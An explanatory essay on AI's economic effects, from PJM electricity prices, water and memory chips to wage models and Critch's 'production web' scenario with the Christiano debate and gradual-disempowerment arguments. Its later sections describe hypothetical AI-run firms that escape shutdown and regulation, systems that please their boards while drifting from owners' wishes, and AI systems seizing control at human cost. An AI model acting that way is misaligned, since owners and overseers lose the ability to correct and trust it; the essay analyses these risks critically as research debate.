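A new customer can also make power cheaper for everyone else. Much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power stations, which cost about the same however much power they deliver. Suppose a region's grid costs $1 billion a year and its customers use 10 TWh, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. A data centre that uses another 5 TWh and needs $200 million a year of new equipment reduces this charge to 8 cents. If the equipment costs $800 million a year, the charge rises to 12 cents. Other customers gain as long as the new equipment costs less than $500 million a year, or if the data centre pays the excess itself.

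Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that American states whose electricity use grew the most between 2019 and 2024 tended to see average prices fall after inflation, while prices generally rose where use shrank. But cheap power attracts data centres, so the growth may not have caused all of the difference. Most of those years also came before grids ran short of spare capacity. TechRadar reports that the IEA has likewise found no consistent link between more data centres and higher prices.

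These findings are consistent with the monitor's estimate for PJM. The Berkeley Lab and Brattle study describes what happened on average when many grids had room for more customers. PJM has failed to buy enough capacity in two auctions in a row. A state can have lower prices for years and then higher prices once its spare capacity is gone.

### Water, land and memory chips

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city went to court to keep the figures from *The Oregonian* newspaper, arguing that they were a trade secret, and released them only after a settlement in 2022. Until then, residents could not weigh Google's water use against the jobs and tax revenue.

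The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including water used to supply their electricity. That is about one seven-thousandth of the fresh water that people take from rivers, lakes and aquifers. It can still matter to a town with a falling water table, because the town can't draw on water from wetter regions. Companies can cool computers with much less water if they use more electricity, which shifts some of the competition from water to electricity.

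Data centres need even less of the world's land. Meta plans at least 2 gigawatts of computing on its 2,250-acre Hyperion site in Louisiana. If every data centre in the world used as much land per gigawatt, today's 120 gigawatts would cover about 550 square kilometres, less than the area of Singapore. Generating the power takes more land. If a square kilometre of solar panels yields 80 gigawatt-hours a year, supplying all 1,000 TWh in 2030 would take 12,500 square kilometres, a little more than the area of Qatar but less than a hundredth of a percent of the world's land.

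Land is scarcer near existing power lines and fibre-optic cables. In Prince William County, Virginia, a homebuilder won permission in 2023 to put data centres on a site where it had planned about 500 houses. People who wanted those houses could not vote in elections for the county board unless they already lived in the county.

Memory chips are probably the clearest case of AI firms outbidding consumers. AI processors need a fast type of memory, and its makers also produce the memory in phones and laptops, so a factory that makes more of one may have to make less of the other. The IEA expects the shortage of fast memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145 in December 2025 and to $205 in February 2026 because memory had become so expensive. Also in December 2025, Micron,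 one of the three largest memory makers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers.

The price of a Raspberry Pi computer rose by about 70 percent within months, which shows how quickly AI firms can outbid other buyers when supply cannot grow in time. A Raspberry Pi is not a necessity like heating, however, and memory makers can build more factories. After past booms they have often built too many, and prices have then collapsed.

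Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the environmental harm from AI falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while a few rich companies collect most of the benefits. They reviewed other people's research and used six interviews as illustration, so their evidence can't establish how large the imbalance is. The examples above only partly fit this conclusion, because Google paid taxes in The Dalles, and data centres provide more than a third of the tax revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has used some of it to lower the tax rate on homes.

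### How people push back

The people who pay higher electricity bills are customers and voters, so they have ways to object that the villagers on the Techa lacked. New Jersey's legislature ordered the state's utility regulator, the Board of Public Utilities, to investigate PJM's capacity market, and the board published *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). In 2025, the board had blamed capacity prices for most of a $23 to $28 increase in monthly household bills. In Georgia, which is outside PJM, voters angry about power bills replaced two of the state's five utility commissioners in November 2025.

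Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November 2026 PJM's market monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it removed data centres from the forecast. PJM refused, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the price limit already protected customers. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that advocates from five states then took the matter to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM. The auction is due to run from December 9 to 15. The monitor has warned that data-centre forecasts could add another $5 billion to $10 billion.

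FERC had already held up another PJM plan over who should pay. After the July shortfall, PJM proposed a one-time purchase of new capacity on contracts of up to 15 years. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) explains that FERC approved most of the design but suspended the plan for five months, partly because PJM had not shown that it would divide the cost fairly among local utilities. FERC was concerned that PJM's measure of growth might miss some large new users, leaving other customers to pay for them. The US Department of Energy had told FERC that large users, "not American households", must pay for the power their projects require. PJM's revised plan, filed in October, would divide the cost according to each area's growth in large users.

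Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centres. Bowring says they can't keep that promise in PJM under its current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction. That would make them pay for the shortage they cause, including the cost of plants built for data centres that never open.

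States can also write special tariffs, which set the terms on which a utility serves large users. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators ordered new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. Developers then cut their requests from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many had apparently been reserving power in several places before choosing one. The tariff protects other customers from paying for unused equipment, but it doesn't stop data centres' demand from raising the price of power.

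Local votes can stop a project in one place. The city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing land for a data centre, after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer responded by changing the design to use far less water and pursuing the project outside the city, where the centre would still need the electricity.

Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. A pause like this can't undo existing approvals or stop data centres that don't need the grid. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Generating power on site is an expensive way to avoid waiting for a grid connection, because companies have to install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than they need in case a generator fails. It also exposes people nearby to exhaust. In Memphis, Tennessee,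 Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines near a mostly Black neighbourhood before it had air permits for them, arguing that temporary turbines did not need any.

The costs also cross state lines. Maryland's official consumer advocate said that hardly any of the data centres behind PJM's rising costs were in Maryland. His office estimates that new transmission lines for data centres, many of them in other states, will add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years. Marylanders can't vote out the officials who approved data centres in other states.

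### If machines could do all the work

In the bidding example, people's spending stayed at $80. A few economists have asked how that would change if machines could do every job. In a 2017 paper on AI and the distribution of income, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued that it depends on whether production needs something nobody can make more of, such as land. If people can increase everything else workers use as fast as they add machines, wages need not keep falling. But if land is fixed, workers share it with more and more machines, so an extra worker adds less to production and earns less.

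A simple model of this kind starts with 100 units of land and 100 people. Output is the square root of land multiplied by the number of workers, human or machine. Under competition, landowners then receive half the output and workers the other half. The table shows what happens when companies add 300 machines that are each as productive as a person:

| | People only | With 300 machines |
|---|---|---|
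| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wage per worker | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Total income of human workers | 50 | 25 |
| Total income of machine owners | 0 | 75 |
| Total income of landowners | 50 | 100 |

The economy has doubled in size while the wage has halved. In the model, a machine can replace a person in any job and technology does not otherwise improve. If better methods doubled the output from the same land and workers, the wage would return to 0.50.

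Matthew Barnett took the argument further in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. (AGI is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) If a person in the example needs 0.30 to live, a wage of 0.25 is too little. Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a job in which they are least far behind the machines. Barnett agrees that people would have work, but points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

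Barnett's argument depends on AI workers multiplying faster than land, factories and other equipment, which is plausible because companies can copy software. With 9,900 machines in the example, the wage falls to 0.05, and technology would have to become ten times as productive to bring it back to 0.50. However, companies would stop adding machines once a new one would earn less than the cost of its chips and power, so a person's wage would fall below subsistence only if a machine could do the same work for less than it costs to keep a person alive. Many people might also prefer a human nurse or musician, which would prevent machines from fully replacing human workers in those jobs.

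Pascual Restrepo reached a less bleak result for wages in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumed that computers could do all economically valuable work and that computing power would keep growing. Computers would then take over all the work that growth depends on, leaving people some of the rest. A worker's wage would approach the value of the computing power needed to replace that worker. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $20 of goods, that person would earn about $20 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. If the economy grew a hundredfold while wages and employment stayed the same, workers' share of income would fall to a hundredth of what it was.

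In Restrepo's model, the long-run wage does not keep falling, because extra computing power never runs short of land or energy. If the same economy had a fixed supply of electricity, the result would be the bidding example, in which people keep spending $80 while AI firms spend more each year. Barnett and Restrepo therefore disagree mainly about whether the resources that machines use can grow along with the machines. The PJM auction is evidence that these resources can fall behind for several years, but it can't show what happens over several decades, when there is time to build power plants.

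People with low wages need not be poor if they have other income. If the workers in the table also owned half the land, their total income would be 75 both before and after the machines arrived. If they owned none, a tax taking a quarter of the landowners' income would restore the 25 the workers lost. Korinek and Stiglitz favour such taxes because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land.

The poorer half of American households own about 1 percent of the shares that households hold, so most people would need transfers to replace a lost wage. The size of the transfer depends on how much the supply of power has grown. In the bidding example, where people have $80 and AI firms have $320, people need $240 of the firms' money to keep 80 of the 100 units of power. If the supply has doubled to 200 units, they need $80, and if it has reached 400, they need no transfer.

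A government could also protect people by reserving some electricity, water or land for them instead of giving them money. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency before homes lose power. A similar rule that applied outside emergencies would let households keep their electricity even if AI firms could outbid them.

Taxes and reserved supplies both depend on people having enough power to pass and enforce the laws, and they might have less of it if automated firms no longer needed them as workers or customers. These measures would also mainly help people in the countries that adopted them. A family in a country with no AI firms to tax could face higher prices for memory chips or fuel, and it has no vote in the countries that could send it money.

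## The production web scenario and the case against it

In March 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how people might lose the power to tax AI firms or reserve electricity for themselves, even if no person or AI system planned to take it. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is about a multipolar world, one with several powerful actors and none dominant. He tells four versions of a story about a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need people.

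### From automated managers to exhausted farmland

The scenario starts with software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The software can also run their staff, so managers automate most of their own jobs, and companies that don't automate fall behind. Automated companies close deals faster with one another than with people. Soon, companies in materials, property, construction and utilities are trading mainly among themselves and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Together they can operate without outside supplies. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with generous payments.

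At first people benefit, because the companies sell them many cheap goods. This also makes the companies hard to regulate, because American competition law mostly addresses harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. The companies have moved from banks to digital currencies, which leaves auditors with no paper trail. By the time people agree that the companies are a danger, people can't live without them or shut them down. The companies no longer need people as workers or customers, and they gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

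Critch says least about this last step. Burning fuel now uses up about 0.002 percent of the air's oxygen a year. Industry would have to consume oxygen about 250 times as fast to halve the supply within a century. Farmland and local water supplies could run short much sooner.

Critch retold the story two years later with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *TASRA* (2023), as an example of harm for which no single company or group is responsible. *TASRA* compares it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies together knocked more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares in minutes, before people reversed the damage. In this version, the software learns its goals by imitating business leaders, so it pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The ending is also less certain, because people may be able to shut the companies down,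 though this would bring decades of hardship and possibly famine, or they may have to fight them.

### Does it matter which company acts?

Critch argues that the story ends the same way whichever company or government takes each step. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will catch up.

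His versions of the story differ in who acts and when. Companies may automate managers or engineers first. Banks may fall behind or automate to keep up. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. In the fastest version, software organisations that make their own contracts are putting up 100,000 free houses a day by the end of the first year, so few people want to stop them. Competition drives every version, because companies that automate more take business from those that automate less.

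If Critch is right, reforming one company achieves little because competitors take its place, just as other whaling boats go out when ten are kept in port. He thinks people probably need to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safe.

The argument is strongest where many companies could take the next step. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of being willing, independently of the others. With 50 companies, the chance that at least one is willing is over 99 percent, but with three it is 27 percent. Many companies could automate their managers, but very few can make the most advanced chips, so a government might stop the process by controlling those few. A later reviewer of Critch's essay objected that he expects much of the economy to adopt the most efficient method every time. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to the change.

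### Why a company would let its owners starve

The essay started a long argument in the comments. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, asked why a company that served its shareholders would let them starve. He argued that such a company, like those in the story, would automate, trade with other automated companies and invest as much as it could, but would eventually hand the proceeds to its owners. If food or clean water ran short, an AI system capable of running factories could put the same effort into securing them. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story are misaligned, and that the best remedy is to make AI systems do what their owners want. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, had read the story the same way.

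Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control of a system that follows its instructions. The directors at first meet regularly with their automated chief executive to correct it. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to carry on without them. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they accept this because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would like all the others to slow down, but they have no agreement to do so, and competition law may forbid one.

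Christiano sees a clear case of misalignment in a system that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the directors really want. A system that will return your property only when you check on it every day is not working for you.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned" is dangerous. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each decision kept 99.99 percent of the remaining fit between a company and its owners' wishes, only about 37 percent would be left after 10,000 decisions. But the fit would fall much less if the owners could restore it every few hundred decisions. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether a company can stop for corrections and still compete with rivals that don't.

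A company can also look successful to investors while harming its owners. Another commenter noted that companies usually try to raise their share price, and might do so by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives.

Even if Christiano is right, his argument applies only to people who own assets. Many households own few shares or none, and a company that serves its shareholders perfectly may do nothing for those households. Christiano considered the unequal division of benefits an important problem, but separate from companies failing their own shareholders. For people without shares, the unequal division could be the more serious problem.

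### Whether generous competitors lose

A company that spends money on people may grow more slowly than one that reinvests everything. The economist Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) develops a general form of this worry, using colonists who spread from star to star. Some colonists might settle down and enjoy each place they reach, while others turn whatever they find into ships for the next journey. The shipbuilders reach new stars first and send out more descendants. After many rounds, nearly everyone at the frontier descends from shipbuilders, even if most of the original colonists wanted something else.

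This is a selection argument, in which the behaviour that spreads fastest becomes the most common even if nobody changes their mind. It depends on weak property rights, because the settlers would have less to fear if they could keep the fast colonists off their resources.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, replied in a 2012 blog post that colonists who care about happiness can spread almost as fast as those who care only about spreading. They can put everything into expansion at first and spend resources on happiness once the frontier has moved on. Until then they only have to keep the intention, which takes very few resources. Selection would then remove colonists who spend early, but patient colonists with the same values could survive.

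Christiano used this reply against Critch. He also estimated that if one group saved 95 percent of its income while everyone else saved 99 percent, the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by only about 31 percent, and the group ends up nearly 6,900 times as rich as it was.

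Critch agreed that supporting people takes few resources in the long run but thought even small amounts could matter early in a race. He imagined two rival countries that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group that cares more about efficiency expands too gradually to alarm the leaders. That country pulls ahead, its rival copies the group's methods to keep up, and soon neither country can get rid of them.

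Christiano asked what advantage the efficient group has over people who also reinvest but mean to use the money for human purposes. If its advantage is a willingness to use unreliable AI, the problem is again one of alignment. Critch suggested that organisations with simple goals can make deals with each other more easily. Christiano doubted this, because an American company that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would lose to one that charged for them. They didn't reach agreement, but Christiano's argument is stronger, since Critch never identified an advantage that people reinvesting for human purposes would lack if they had reliable AI.

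Critch's argument is stronger on timing. Giving 8 billion people $10,000 a year each would cost $80 trillion, about 60 percent of the world economy when Critch and Shulman were writing, by Shulman's figure of just over $130 trillion. If the economy grew a hundredfold, the share would fall to 0.6 percent. Most people now support themselves by working, so the dangerous period would come after machines had replaced most workers but before the economy had grown much.

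Food may stay expensive even after that if machines compete for a fixed supply of land. Farming takes up a little under half of the world's habitable land, and a richer economy does not necessarily need less land to feed everyone. Christiano thought it implausible that a liveable environment would become very expensive relative to the size of the economy.

### Whether AI systems could agree to stop

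An example adapted from one in the same discussion shows how nearly aligned systems could do great damage. Ten AI systems each value a point of human welfare at 0.9 and a point of control over resources at 0.1. Any of them can take 100 points of control from the others, but doing so reduces human welfare by 10 points. Each system values the control it would gain at 10 and the welfare lost at 9, so all ten do it. Their gains and losses of control cancel out, and people lose 100 points of welfare.

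Each system is then 90 worse off by its own measure, so all ten have a strong reason to agree on restraint. Kosoy proposed that people could leave the design of such agreements to the AI systems, provided each one served its owner well. A system would have a reason to make itself more cooperative if it thought its rivals might do the same. Shulman expected capable systems to manage such cooperation, but thought it would be harder for people to cooperate earlier, while they were developing AI.

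*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, contains an agreement of this kind. American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new system whose main task is to enforce a treaty between them.

Such a solution might come too late if companies had already handed control to weaker systems that were good at business but bad at diplomacy. Owners might also reject an agreement that their AI recommended. An adviser that has to obey the law and the government might refuse to help citizens change how they were governed, even if it recognised that they were losing power.

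The agreement in the example protects people because all ten systems give the most weight to human welfare in general. If each counted only its owner's welfare, the systems could still stop harming one another's owners. But like the factories that agree on a cleaner lake for their own benefit, they would have no reason to protect anyone else.

### How owners and voters could lose their power

People now own the companies, elect many of the governments and write the laws, so they would enter an automated economy with influence that the victims in the earlier cases never had. Whales had no control over the whaling companies, and the villagers on the Techa could not vote on the plutonium plant. For the production web to harm people as Critch describes, they would first have to lose their influence over companies and governments.

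*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if each AI system did what its user asked. It holds that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because all three depend on people. Pay for work makes up about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If machines did the work, companies and governments would have less need to keep people healthy, educated or content, and people would find it harder to steer them.

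| Who has power now | Why it works | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | They choose directors and can sell their shares | AI systems make investments too quickly for people to follow |
| Taxpayers | The government needs their income | The government lives on taxes from AI firms |
| Voters | Politicians need their support | Politicians rely on AI to advise them and to draft laws that few people understand |
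| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders | Machines replace them |
| Protesters | The government fears unrest | AI surveillance lets it stop protests before they start |

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, they can't afford necessities, as with the households in the electricity example, whose $80 buys less and less power.

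Some of these powers look more durable than others. Many shareholders already don't know what their pension fund is doing but still receive the dividends. An owner who can't follow a company's decisions loses money only if someone stops paying and no court intervenes. The outcome then depends on the government, which enforces property rights but can also take property away, as happened to the Māori tribes of the Whanganui River.

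Governments that don't need their citizens' taxes provide some evidence about what happens next. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But in 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that rising oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Even an oil state also needs people to staff its army and hospitals, whereas a fully automated state would not.

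Retired people also do well in many democracies although they no longer work, because they vote and own property. This suggests that people can keep political power without being economically useful. The example is weaker evidence about a country where nobody is economically useful, since today's retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves.

If a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they become more dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Giving people shares in the firms would make them less dependent on yearly decisions about benefits, though they would still need courts to protect their shares.

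Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. A loss of power in one area could then speed up losses in the others. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a convincing plan for preventing this.

### Competition between states

A government that wanted to keep people in charge might worry about falling behind one that didn't. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2024 that international competition pushes states towards whatever internal arrangements the technology of the time makes advantageous. Kulveit and colleagues cite the view that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged governments to pay for schools and extend political rights. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove part of that incentive.

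Some historical evidence suggests that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad examined two hundred years of technology adoption and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* finds that the effect of competition on states depends on how densely they are packed. It produces larger and more centralised states where they are densely packed, and larger but less centralised empires where they are not. Neither study tests whether competing governments give up control of their own technology.

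Shulman thought the leading powers could stop a race that was about to kill everyone. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's output and China more than $14 trillion, so a few governments could force companies and smaller countries to slow down. They could give up a lot of growth and still stay ahead. Their leaders would also be saving their own lives, so the problem is more like avoiding nuclear war than paying to protect the climate for other people.

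His argument depends on AI advisers that warn governments honestly and in time. He acknowledged that the leading powers might lose this ability if small companies or countries could match their AI. His argument also covers only dangers that threaten the leaders themselves. They would have much less reason to stop a race that ruined farmland in poor countries but left Washington and Beijing comfortable.

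Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology and cause human extinction this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at no more than about 3 percent. Both figures are personal judgements, and he said they had fallen over the previous three years as researchers and governments paid more attention to the danger.

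### Whether people would let it happen

In both stories, people lose power with surprisingly little resistance. Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people who lost their work or influence would organise, and that governments would react. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use.

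The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation. But Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that the Swing Riots helped reformers win seats in the 1831 election, and the new parliament gave more men the vote. The writers succeeded because studios still needed them. These cases suggest that resistance works best while companies need workers and governments fear unrest. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both conditions.

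People might act early enough. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. He also expects people whose jobs and savings depend on AI companies to oppose those who resist. A conflict between the two groups could slow automation, or it could persuade a frightened government to automate its police.

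Jedlička also doubts that all countries would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and stronger protection for workers, while China's government keeps tight control over its companies. Such differences could leave some populations with much more power than others. In Critch's version with competing governments, the strict countries eventually have to relax their rules or decline. A country might resist that pressure and accept slower growth to keep people in charge, but that would be much harder if it expected a rival to attack.
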